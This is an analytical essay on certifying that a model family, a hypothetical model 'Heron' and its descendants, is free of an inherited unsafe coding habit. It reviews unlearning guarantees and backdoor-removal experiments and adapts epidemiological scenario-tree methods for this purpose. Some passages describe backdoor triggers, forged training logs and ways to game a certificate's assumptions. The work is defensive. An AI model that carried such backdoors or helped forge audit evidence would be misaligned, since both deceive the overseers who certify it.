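*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines removal as exact if the cleaned models have the same probability distribution as models trained without the deleted data. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Retraining from scratch without the deleted data meets this definition, and Bourtoule and colleagues say that it gives the data's owner a certificate of removal.

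When people ask a company to delete their records for privacy, the company knows which records to delete, but nobody has a complete list of the examples that taught a model an unwanted behavior. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two problems. "Untraining" should produce the model that would have resulted without a particular set of examples, while "unlearning" should produce the one that would have resulted without any example of the behavior, including those that nobody has found. The paper cites experiments in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically when the developer knew only some of the corrupted data.

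If Heron's developer deletes 10,000 programs with unsafe queries and another 50,000 remain, even perfect retraining will probably produce another carrier. Deleting all 60,000 may not be enough either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that generative models routinely produce material they never saw in training.

A certifier also needs a reason to believe that the retraining took place. Neither the finished weights nor a training log can prove it. Different datasets can produce the same weights, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest developer could keep the old model and rewrite its log. For each training step that used a forbidden example, the developer finds permitted examples that would have changed the weights almost identically, and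 lists those instead. The paper concludes that an outsider can check only that the developer ran a particular procedure, and only if the procedure allows for an audit. For the Herons, an independent auditor would have to check the data and watch the retraining.

### Training in separate parts

Retraining a large model for every deletion takes a great deal of compute. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the compute needed by dividing the data into separate parts, called shards, and training one model on each. A vote among the models decides each answer. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a copy saved before training reached that example.

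With 20 shards, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model recovered most of that loss.

The savings depend on how many shards the deletions affect. If 30 bad documents are scattered at random over 20 shards, they land in about 16 of them on average:

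20 × (1 − 0.95³⁰) ≈ 15.7

A habit like Heron's probably comes from thousands of documents, so the developer would have to retrain every part. Partitioning helps more when the bad data comes from one known source that the developer kept in its own shard.

*IDSISA* (2026), a variant of partitioned training that can use distillation in retraining, calls a deletion exact if the retrained part never receives the deleted examples as input. It doesn't claim that parts retrained by distillation have the same distribution as ordinary retraining would produce. By the input standard, Finch would be free of Heron's bad documents because it received only Heron-Law's answers, but it could still have learned the habit from those answers.

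### Certified removal

Some methods change the existing model instead of retraining it, and prove a limit on how much the result can differ from a retrained model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call this certified removal. Their more general definition requires that, for every dataset, every deleted example and every set of models *T*,

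Pr[*M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *T*] ≤ exp(*ε*) · Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *x*) ∈ *T*] + *δ*

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The symbols mean:

- *D* is the original training data, *x* is the example to remove, and *D* ∖ *x* is the data without it.
- *A* is the training procedure, so *A*(*D*) is the original model and *A*(*D* ∖ *x*) is a retrained one.
- *M* is the removal procedure, which takes the original model, the data and the example, and produces the cleaned model.
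- *ε* limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At *ε* = 0 the ratio is 1, as with exact retraining.
- *δ* is a small additional allowance for cases that exceed this ratio.

To apply this to a behavior, let *T* be the set of all models that count as carriers. Suppose a retrained Heron would have a 1% chance of being a carrier, with *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.001. The cleaned Heron's chance is then at most 1.65 × 1% + 0.1%, or about 1.75%. But if the retrained Heron's chance were 60%, the swapped inequality, applied to the models that aren't carriers, would give the cleaned Heron at least a (40% − 0.1%) / 1.65, or about 24%, chance of being clean. Its chance of being a carrier could still be as high as 76%, so the guarantee would be of little use. The guarantee only limits how much the cleaned model's chances can differ from the retrained model's, so somebody still has to show that the retrained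 model would lack the behavior.

The definition also covers families of derived models. *T* could be the set of models whose 4-bit copies are carriers, or whose copies become carriers after fine-tuning on contracts, and the same limit would apply as long as the later changes don't bring back the deleted data. Rounding undid many of the repairs in unlearning benchmarks, but it can't make a certified model differ from a retrained one by more than *ε* and *δ* allow.

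Similar weights alone don't provide this protection. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which one weight is zero unless a particular example was in the training data. A repair that leaves this weight tiny but not zero still reveals that the example was there. Their method therefore adds random noise during training to hide whatever the repair leaves behind.

### Why most guarantees don't cover language models

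The proof by Guo and colleagues covers linear models with a convex error function, meaning that the error forms a single bowl when plotted against the weights. The method can calculate where the bottom of the bowl moves when an example is removed. A large language model's error has many valleys, and removing data could have sent training into a different one. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says that its proofs should extend to some functions of this kind, but that nobody has verified the conditions for transformers, the design behind most language models.

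Other methods drop the single bowl but require a smooth error function, and often a known limit on how sharply it can curve. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid all these assumptions. They shrink the weights to a maximum total length *C*₀ if necessary, then fine-tune on the remaining data, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise at every step. For *T* steps (here a number, not a set), learning rate *γ* and gradient limit *C*₁, the basic version requires noise with variance

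*σ*² = 9 · ln(1/*δ*) · (*C*₀ + *C*₁*γT*)² / (*ε*²*T*)

in every weight. Formally, this covers language models, but the noise would be enormous. With 8 billion weights, 10,000 steps, *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.00001, the noise in a single step would be at least 9,000 times as long as the whole vector of weights. A tighter calculation would reduce this somewhat, but the model would still be destroyed many times over.

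*DP2Unlearning* (2025) presents a guaranteed unlearning method for language models and reports that it uses nearly 50% less compute than retraining. That could make it worthwhile for a small model, but a large one would still require a great deal of compute.

Audits can expose false guarantees. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained models with a random half of some candidate data, ran the removal method, and tried to guess which half each model had seen. The more often they guessed correctly, the larger *ε* had to be. For methods with proofs, the smallest *ε* consistent with the guesses was very small. For common methods without proofs, such as fine-tuning on the remaining data, it often exceeded 50. At *ε* = 50 the ratio in the definition could be as high as 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee would be meaningless. A low *ε* in an audit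 doesn't prove that a guarantee holds, since a better auditor might have guessed correctly more often.

### Distilling a cleaned model into a blank one

A less demanding approach is supported by some encouraging experiments but no proof. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained another model on the English alone.

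The bilingual model first learned to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly in both languages. When both models were then fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. But a student that started with random weights and trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Outputs alone therefore couldn't show whether the knowledge was gone, and the student's starting weights strongly affected how fast it learned Korean.

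In practice, a developer has no English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used three ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the model's Korean, then distilled each resulting model into a blank student. All the students relearned Korean more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the English-only model. A similar experiment on removing multiplication and division also mostly worked, but less well when unlearning had left more of the skill in place.

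Training a blank student costs about as much as training a model from scratch, although the developer can skip labeling all the data. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the cleaned model instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − *α*) × cleaned weights + *αβ* × random noise

Here *α* sets how much of the old model to discard and *β* scales the noise. They then distilled the cleaned model into the damaged copy. A larger *α* made relearning slower but required more training. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

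Those results come from small models. On Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion weights, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

Whether distillation passes on a trait probably depends on what the teacher's outputs contain. In the Korean experiment, the teacher kept some knowledge in its weights but had stopped showing it, and the student learned from the cleaned teacher's responses to Korean text. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference still affected the lists of numbers it wrote, and the student picked up the preference from them.

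Distillation should therefore help if the repair has removed the behavior from the teacher's outputs, including the probabilities, on the student's training prompts, but it is risky if the teacher still has a tendency toward the behavior. Using a damaged copy of the teacher as the student may be riskier than using a blank model, because the copy keeps some of the teacher's weights and subliminal learning works best between similar models, though nobody seems to have tested this. The abilities that Lee and colleagues removed take a lot of data to relearn, so their results are weaker evidence about a habit such as writing unsafe queries, which any capable model could pick up quickly.

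### Removing one backdoor and losing others

A repair sometimes removes more than its target. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, became positive or negative, wrote in all capitals or all lowercase, or said its name was Bob or Alice.

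The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and followed by the normal continuation. Twenty training steps were enough. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing any one of the German, capitals or lowercase backdoors also removed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost untouched. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect, so further training alone didn't explain the loss of the other backdoors.

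The Bob and Alice backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other backdoors in every model. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a different or sturdier mechanism. They also found that a removal tended to spread to a second backdoor when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing that backdoor directly. This similarity helps explain the spread, but a certifier can't measure it for an unknown backdoor because the calculation requires the trigger.

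One proposal is to plant known backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that an attacker's backdoors disappear too. This could be a sensible extra precaution. But all eight triggers in the experiments consisted of three odd words in a row, so the models may have learned to ignore any phrase of that form. A different kind of trigger, such as the user writing in Hindi, might well survive. A certifier shouldn't count the removal of one backdoor as evidence that a model has no others.

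### What each guarantee covers in the Heron family

If the developer trains a new Heron and proves that it learned nothing from the bad documents, the proof covers the new Heron and models made from it, but not the five existing descendants, which came from the old Heron.

*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer can remove one parent's fine-tuning data from a merged model by subtracting that parent's changes. If nobody has kept those changes, the developer needs the original data and must repeat the training precisely enough to produce identical weights. Subtraction wouldn't remove the habit from Heron-Mix in either case, because the habit is in the common ancestor's weights.

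Finch has the opposite problem, because Heron-Law influenced all of it. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) explains that removing data from a teacher normally means retraining the whole student. The paper's method avoids this by dividing both models into parts and training each part of the student only on its own group of teacher parts. Finch's developer would have had to set this up before training.

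New training data can also bring the behavior back. Since Heron's release, people may have published programs that it wrote. If the developer of the new Heron deletes the original bad documents but collects these programs from the web, the new model can learn the behavior from them. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only the deleted documents.

Privacy researchers have found a related weakness. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that some deletion guarantees fail when people choose what to delete after seeing what a published model reveals. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives an example where the cleaned model reveals a deleted record even though the procedure satisfies a standard definition of unlearning. Heron's developer would also choose deletions by studying Heron, so a certifier should check whether the guarantee still holds when deletions are chosen this way.

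The developer should therefore exclude any text it can recognize as written by a Heron model from the new training data. Text from before Heron's release is safest. Starting from new random weights might also reduce the risk of subliminal learning from any Heron text that remains.

### Rebuild, repair or withdraw

Rebuilding from a clean Heron is the best option wherever the developer still has the data and instructions for a descendant. Most descendants cost far less to make than Heron did, and the evidence about the clean Heron helps support each model rebuilt from it. Heron-Mix can be rebuilt only once its parents are clean.

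| Model | How to rebuild it | If nobody can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Heron-Law | Fine-tune the new Heron on the same contracts | Repair |
| Heron-Law-4bit | Quantize the new Heron-Law | Quantize a repaired Heron-Law, or withdraw |
| Heron-Nurse | Train a new adapter on the new Heron | Merge the adapter into Heron and repair the result |
| Heron-Mix | Merge the new Heron-Law and Heron-Nurse | Withdraw, unless many people depend on it |
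| Finch | Distill the new Heron-Law's answers into a blank model | Repair with safe coding answers from an outside model |

The developer also needs to check the contracts and medical notes for text written by the old Herons. Rebuilt models still need testing, because the developer may have missed some of the bad documents and the fine-tuning could reintroduce the habit.

If retraining Heron costs too much, the developer could repair it, distill the repaired model into a blank or damaged copy, and rebuild the descendants from that copy. This would give weaker evidence than retraining, but one thorough repair to Heron is easier to examine than five separate repairs.

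When a descendant needs its own repair, the choice of method matters. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, then compared ways of stopping it. Fine-tuning on correct answers reduced the rate of following hints from 70.3% to 6.0%, but the rate rose to 11.5% after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Their own method, which also makes the model practice recovering from answers that have started to go wrong, reduced the rate to 1.7%, and the same further training raised it to 3.8%. Before the further training, the two methods differed by only about five test questions, so their ranking is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

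Withdrawal is right for a model that nobody can rebuild or convincingly repair, and for the old version of every replaced model. A little-used quantized copy may not be worth repairing or replacing. If a carrier has many users or descendants, its developer should offer a clean replacement at the same time, or people will have a good reason to keep the old one. Heron's developer can't withdraw a suspected descendant like Kestrel if somebody else publishes it. Unless Kestrel's owner agrees to act, the certifier has to leave it on the list as a possible carrier.

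## Calculating the probability that no descendant carries the behavior

Suppose a certifier has tested every Heron model that anyone could find and obtain, and all the results are negative. Each result has its own chance of being wrong, and some models remain untested. A certificate needs one number that accounts for both problems.

Epidemiologists have a standard method, the *scenario tree*, for calculating the probability that a population is free of infection. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) describes the method, and Meletis and colleagues consider it the current reference for proving freedom from infection. The analyst assumes that the infection is present at the design prevalence, lists every step between an infection and its detection, and calculates how likely the whole surveillance program would have been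 to find at least one case.

### Multiplying the steps to detection

Polio in Nigeria is a useful example because the outcome is known. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, divided surveillance there into two routes. The first depends on doctors noticing paralyzed children and has four steps:

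| Step | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| The infection causes paralysis | 0.005 |
| Somebody reports the paralysis to the health service | 0.9 |
| Health workers collect usable stool samples | 0.99 |
| The laboratory detects the virus | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.0043 |

This route therefore has only about a 1 in 230 chance of detecting an infection, almost entirely because so few infections cause paralysis. The second route, wastewater sampling, detects an infection only if the person lives near a sampling site, a worker takes a sample while the person is shedding virus, the sample is good enough, and the laboratory finds the virus in it. In an average district and month, only about 3% of people lived within five kilometers of an active site.

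If *u* is the probability of detecting one infected child, *d* the design prevalence and *N* the number of children in a district, the probability of detecting at least one infection there is

1 − (1 − *d* · *u*)ᴺ

To combine two routes with sensitivities *S*₁ and *S*₂, Nightingale and colleagues multiply their chances of missing the virus:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂)

The result, *S*, is the surveillance sensitivity. This last formula holds only if one route's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Martin and colleagues' method can correct for such links between routes, and between the animals or people within one route, but only if the analyst knows about them.

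A tree for the Herons would have fewer steps. The certifier has to find and obtain a carrier, the test has to include the condition under which it misbehaves, and the carrier then has to show the behavior and the grader recognize it. If the probabilities of these three steps are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95, the certifier has a 17% chance of detecting any one carrier.

### From sensitivity to a probability of freedom

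*S* is the chance of finding carriers if they exist. People who rely on a certificate want to know how likely it is that no carriers exist, given that the tests found none. To calculate this from *S*, the certifier also needs a *prior*, the probability *p*, assigned before testing, that the behavior is present.

Imagine 1,000 model families, with *p* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.6. Carriers are present in 500 of them, and testing exposes 300 of those. That leaves 700 families with only negative results, of which 500 really are free, or 71%. In general,

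probability of freedom = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pS*)

This is Bayes' rule under the usual assumption that the program has perfect overall specificity. "Free" here means that the prevalence of any remaining carriers is below the design prevalence.

The polio calculation repeats this step every month, starting from the previous month's result, adjusted slightly for the chance that the virus has arrived from abroad.

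### How Nigeria's virus survived 23 months of negative results

Nigeria found no wild poliovirus between August 2014 and June 2016. Nightingale and colleagues estimate that surveillance had a 5–9% chance of detecting the virus in any one month, if at least one of the country's 774 districts had 1 infection per 100,000 children. At a constant 7% a month, the chance of missing the virus for 23 months in a row is 0.93²³, or 0.19. With their prior of 0.5, the probability that the virus was gone is 1/(1 + 0.19), or 84%, close to their estimate of 85% (uncertainty interval 77–90%).

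In July 2016, wild poliovirus paralyzed two children in the northeastern state of Borno. Two more cases followed in August. According to Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, the closest known relative of these viruses had last been found in Borno in 2013, so the virus had been spreading there the whole time.

An earlier model, in Famulare (2015), *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, supported more confidence in elimination. It put the probability at 84% as of March 31, 2015, after only eight months without a case. If the virus had survived, the probability of a new case by the end of 2015 was 99% according to the paper's abstract, or 95% according to its results section. The next case did not appear until July 2016. Under the model, a surviving virus had at most a 5% chance of causing no new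 case by the end of 2015, which suggests that an assumption was wrong.

The likely cause is Famulare's openly stated assumption that surveillance was equally sensitive everywhere, which let the model ignore where infected people lived. In Borno, an armed insurgency had put about half of all settlements out of reach, and no polio work took place in the areas that insurgents held. Famulare had also run a pessimistic version in which surveillance caught only half of all cases, and it still gave a 93% chance of elimination by the end of 2015 if no case appeared. But surveillance that misses half the cases everywhere will still soon detect a surviving virus, whereas the virus can circulate for years in a place where surveillance misses nearly all of them.

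Nigeria's program knew about the inaccessible areas, but *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* reports that many people in the program believed the populations there were too small and scattered to sustain the virus. The routine statistics didn't reveal the problem either. Most districts reported paralysis cases at far above the target rate, and Borno alone reported 354 in 2015.

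A blind spot in surveillance would lower the probability of freedom. Suppose there had been a 20% chance (an invented figure) that any surviving virus was confined to places where surveillance could not detect it. The chance of 23 negative months despite the virus would then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.19, or 0.35, and the probability of freedom would fall from 84% to 74%. More months of the same surveillance could never raise it above 1/1.2, or 83%. The published interval of 77–90% covers uncertainty about the steps in the tree, but not the possibility that the tree omitted part of the country.

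For the second silent period, from 2016 to the certification of Africa in August 2020, Nightingale and colleagues calculate a 98% probability of freedom, and nobody has found wild poliovirus in Nigeria since. They regard both periods as support for the method. The second fits well, but the first is weaker support, because a forecaster who had said 50% throughout would have looked more accurate in July 2016. Still, 85% is too low to justify a certificate, so anyone who followed the calculation would have kept looking for the virus.

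The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. An average Nigerian district has roughly 100,000 children under 15, so a prevalence of 1 per 100,000 means about one infected child. Since only 0.5% of infections cause paralysis, paralysis surveillance should detect the virus in well under 1% of months. But in the study, paralysis surveillance alone raises the probability of freedom from 50% to 75% in 23 months, which requires a detection probability of nearly 5% a month. A prevalence of 1 per 10,000 would fit much better, yet the study describes that as a looser alternative that gave a misleadingly high probability of freedom by mid-2015. Adjustments for each district's risk and reporting rate may explain the gap, but they would have to be very large.

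### A thousand descendants and five carriers

Suppose Heron has 1,000 descendants, and the certifier wants to be able to detect as few as five carriers among them, a design prevalence of 0.5%. A test that includes the right condition detects a carrier with probability 0.95. The chance that it does include that condition, the factor *c* from the testing of single models, is 0.6. The prior is 0.5. (The counts are invented.)

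If the certifier tests all 1,000 models and each carrier has its own unrelated condition, the test misses any given carrier with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.43. It misses all five carriers with probability 0.43⁵, or 0.015. Surveillance sensitivity is therefore 0.985 and the probability of freedom is 98.6%, which seems high enough to justify a certificate.

Suppose that all five carriers misbehave only when people write in Hindi. The certifier will almost certainly catch at least one if the test prompts include Hindi, and will miss all five if they don't. The sensitivity is therefore about 0.60, and the probability of freedom is 71%, even though no single test has become worse.

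Usually the certifier can't test every model either. If only a random 300 are available, each carrier has a 30% chance of being among them, and with a shared condition

*S* = 0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.95)⁵] ≈ 0.49

| Models tested | Each carrier has its own condition | All carriers share one condition |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | *S* = 0.985, freedom 98.6% | *S* = 0.60, freedom 71% |
| A random 300 | *S* = 0.61, freedom 72% | *S* = 0.49, freedom 66% |

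The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth for a family like the Herons. Its members got the behavior from the same source, so they are likely to share a trigger. Testing five fine-tuned copies of one model therefore gives fewer independent chances of detecting the behavior than testing five cows from different herds gives of detecting an infection.

The sharing won't always be complete. In Sumit and colleagues' distillation experiments, some students responded to a trigger in different positions than their teachers did. A certifier who thinks the two columns are equally likely can average the sensitivities, which gives 0.79 for a full test and an 83% probability that no descendant carries the behavior.

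The lower row may be too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the 300 available models were a random sample. Most models on Hugging Face name no parent, and the ones a certifier can't find may come from developers who also do less testing. If all five carriers were among the 700 missing models, as the virus was in the inaccessible parts of Borno, the tests could not find them.

The estimate of *c* comes from only 20 positive controls, so *c* could also be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.81. If the carriers share a condition, the probability after a full test that no descendant carries the behavior then ranges from 61% to 84%.

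European regulators faced similar uncertainty about scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats. Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, assessed whether Slovenia had tested enough animals each year to be 95% sure of detecting scrapie at a prevalence of 0.1%. In laboratory evaluations, the approved tests had detected at least 99.6% of infected samples. But when researchers tested whole infected goat herds, the tests detected only 47–64% of infected animals, partly because the disease reaches the sampled part of the brain late. Nobody had comparable figures for sheep.

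Di Piazza and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with test sensitivities down to 50%. Slovenia had tested enough animals in every year from 2016 to 2023 if the tests caught at least 90% of infections. At 80%, it had tested enough in only three of the eight years, and the assessment lists no year as sufficient at sensitivities below 80%. Di Piazza and colleagues also required the surveillance sensitivity to reach 95% at the fifth percentile of their simulations instead of on average. A certifier could likewise base the certificate on the low end of the range for *c*.

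### Running the same test again

After a full test with a shared condition has given 71%, it is tempting to repeat the test every month and update the probability each time, as in the polio calculation. Treating each round as new evidence would give these results:

| Rounds of the same test | Calculated as if independent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 86% | 71% |
| 3 | 94% | 71% |
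| 5 | 99% | 71% |

The correct figure doesn't change, because prompts that left out Hindi in the first round leave it out in the fifth.

Repeating surveillance makes more sense for polio, because each month brings new infections, some in people who live near a sampling site or become paralyzed. But the months were not fully independent either, because the same blind spot in Borno persisted throughout the 23 months. Nightingale and colleagues acknowledge that inaccessibility could affect both paralysis reports and wastewater sampling, and they found a weak correlation of 0.28 between the sensitivities of the two routes. They expect that correcting for it would lengthen their timelines only slightly. That may be true of the correlation between routes, but a persistent blind spot also makes results from different months dependent on each other.

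To raise the probability of freedom, the certifier needs prompts that could catch what the first set missed, and can use the positive controls to check whether a new set does. Suppose the first set caught 12 of 20 controls with hidden conditions, and a second set, written by different people, catches three of the remaining eight. Together they catch 15 of 20, so *c* rises to about 0.75 and the probability of freedom after a full test rises from 71% to 80%. If the second set caught only the same 12, it would not raise the probability, however many prompts it contained.

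The controls also help in deciding which tests to run next. With a shared condition and only 300 models tested, the probability that no descendant carries the behavior is 66%. Testing the other 700 with the old prompts would raise it to 71%. Running the second set of prompts on the same 300 would raise it to 72%, with fewer than half as many extra tests.

### Weighting tests toward likely carriers

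Random sampling wastes tests on models that are unlikely to be carriers. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* (2011), Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues calculated how much Switzerland could save by focusing its checks for two cattle diseases on high-risk farms. For one of them, a respiratory infection called IBR, they used five risk factors, such as importing cattle or sending them to summer pastures with other herds.

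An ordinary sample would have needed 2,259 farms to detect a prevalence of 0.2% with 99% sensitivity. The study needed 1,241, made up of 1,158 farms chosen at random and 83 high-risk farms. Each group alone gave 90% sensitivity, so the chance that both miss the disease is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For the second disease, where the risk factors were weaker, the reduction was much smaller, from 2,243 farms to 1,750.

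In theory, a few dozen farms with all five risk factors would have been enough for IBR, but only one such farm existed. In addition, the relative risks were expert estimates, because Switzerland had been free of both diseases since 1994. The random sample protects against some of that uncertainty because it would still work if the experts were wrong.

For the Herons, the certifier first has to decide how much likelier some models are to be carriers. Di Piazza and colleagues use a formula that keeps the overall design prevalence fixed. If group *i* has relative risk *rᵢ* and makes up a share *sᵢ* of the population, the assumed prevalence in that group is

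*dᵢ* = *d* · *rᵢ* / (*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + …)

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 descendants are quantized copies or merges that contain little of any repaired model, and each is ten times as likely to be a carrier as each of the other 800. The sum in the formula is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8. With an overall prevalence of 0.5%, the assumed prevalence is about 1.8% in the first group and 0.18% in the second. On average, about 3.6 of every five carriers would be in the first group.

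If the certifier can run only 300 tests, the best plan is to test all 200 likely carriers and a random 100 of the others. Each carrier then has a 75% chance of being tested instead of 30%.

| Choice of 300 models | Freedom if conditions differ | Freedom if carriers share a condition |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 72% | 66% |
| 200 likely carriers and 100 others | 94% | 71% |

With a shared condition, the 300 well-chosen tests are almost as good as testing all 1,000 models, but the prompts still limit the result to 71%.

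The improvement depends on the factor of ten. If the 200 models are no more likely than the rest to carry the behavior, the targeted plan is no better than a random one, and the higher figures are wrong. Di Piazza and colleagues estimated relative risks from more than five million tests on sheep and goats, and found that animals that had died or been culled were 1.61 times as likely to have scrapie as those slaughtered for food. Nobody has comparable data on model families, so a certifier would have to guess the factor from experiments on merging and fine-tuning, and should report the result for several values of it.

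Targeting can also find carriers that a broad survey misses. After a dangerous fox tapeworm was discovered in Sweden, the first national survey found it in three of 2,985 foxes. For *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* (2016), Miller, Olsson and colleagues then collected fox droppings from fields where the voles that carry the parasite were likely to live. They found it in 41 of 714 samples and in all four regions they searched, including two where it hadn't been known to occur. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one infected fox can leave many droppings and the team deliberately included two regions known to be infected. But finding the parasite in the other two regions is good evidence that targeting works.

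### How the design prevalence can produce a misleading result

Work on the same tapeworm shows how much a claim of freedom can depend on the design prevalence. *Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) used ten years of negative tests on foxes, pigs, voles and other animals, and concluded that Sweden had a 99% probability of being free of the parasite at the end of 2009. The design prevalence for foxes was 1%, as European food safety authorities had suggested.

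The paper came out in February 2011, the same month that Sweden first detected the parasite (Isaksson, Hagström and colleagues, 2014, *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*). A follow-up survey of 2,985 foxes put the prevalence at about 0.1%, a tenth of the level that the calculation had assumed.

Wahlström and colleagues had published the figures needed to foresee this. When they lowered the design prevalence in foxes to 0.5%, Sweden's probability of freedom fell to 95%, and at 0.05% to 54%. For Norway, the figures were 90% and 35%. Finland's stayed at 98% because biologists there had also dissected nearly 20,000 voles and other small rodents. The 99% for Sweden was a reasonable answer to whether 1% of foxes were infected, but most readers would have taken it to mean that Sweden had no infected foxes.

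A certifier could deliberately exploit this to get a good result. The next table uses the same test as before and makes the more favorable assumption, that each carrier has its own condition.

| Carriers the program undertakes to detect | Freedom after testing 50 random models | Freedom after testing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | more than 99.9% |
| 5 | 54% | 98.6% |
| 1 | 51% | 70% |

After testing only 50 models, the certifier could announce a 95% probability that the family is free of the behavior, while defining "free" in the small print to allow up to 99 carriers. If a single carrier could do serious harm, the relevant row is the bottom one, where even testing every model gives a probability of only 70%.

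The best protection is to have someone other than the certifier set the design prevalence. European law sets it at 0.1% for scrapie, and the Swiss study took its 0.2% from an international animal health code. No such standard exists for AI models, so a certifier should at least fix the number before testing, like the claim's other terms, and report it in the same sentence as the probability.

### How the prior can do the same

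The prior is even easier to abuse, because nobody can measure it. The table shows the probability that the family is free of the behavior for three priors, both without testing and with testing at a sensitivity of 0.60.

| Prior probability that the behavior is present | Freedom with no tests | Freedom with *S* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 22% |

A developer who is confident in a repair could set *p* to 0.05 and have a 95% probability of freedom before running any tests. The tests would then raise that probability by three percentage points, so the result would mostly reflect the developer's own opinion.

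A prior of 0.5 may be too optimistic for the Herons. The source model had the behavior, and many descendants inherited its weights almost unchanged, so *p* should be close to 1 before any repairs. A lower value is reasonable for known descendants that the developer has rebuilt from a clean Heron, but not for unrepaired models that other people made. Nightingale and colleagues raise the same concern about Nigeria, where 0.5 could be optimistic just one month after a detected case.

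The prior matters less when surveillance is strong. When Wahlström and colleagues lowered their prior probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.2, the estimated probability that Sweden was free of infection in 2000, when there had been little testing, rose from 53% to 82%. By the end of 2009, the change made no difference. A certifier can check how much the prior matters by repeating the calculation with *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9. If the results differ a lot, most of the confidence comes from the prior.

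The scrapie rules avoid the problem by not using a prior. They require only a surveillance sensitivity of 95% at the fixed design prevalence. A certificate for a model family could do the same, or it could state *S* alongside the probability of freedom so that readers can apply their own prior.

At *p* = 0.5, a 95% probability of freedom requires a sensitivity of about 0.95. If the carriers may share a condition, *c* has to be at least that high, because testing more models can't make up for prompts that leave the condition out. To show with 95% confidence that *c* is high enough, the testers would have to catch all of about 55 positive controls with hidden conditions.

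## Stored copies, waiting periods and the return of the behavior

A probability of freedom describes a family on the day of the last test. After that, somebody could fine-tune an old copy of Heron and publish a new carrier. Polio programs face the same risk of return. They wait for years after the last known case because the virus may still be spreading undetected, and they lock up or destroy stored virus so that it can't escape.

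### Why polio programs wait

Type 1 poliovirus paralyzes about 1 in 200 of the susceptible people it infects. If it infects 200 susceptible people, the chance that none of them develops paralysis is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. That chance falls to 5% after about 600 infections. Wild type 2 paralyzes only about 1 in 2,000, so the chance of no paralysis is still 5% after about 6,000 infections.

The virus survives only by infecting new people, though, and each infection could produce a visible case. The longer a population goes without a visible case, the more likely it is that the virus is gone.

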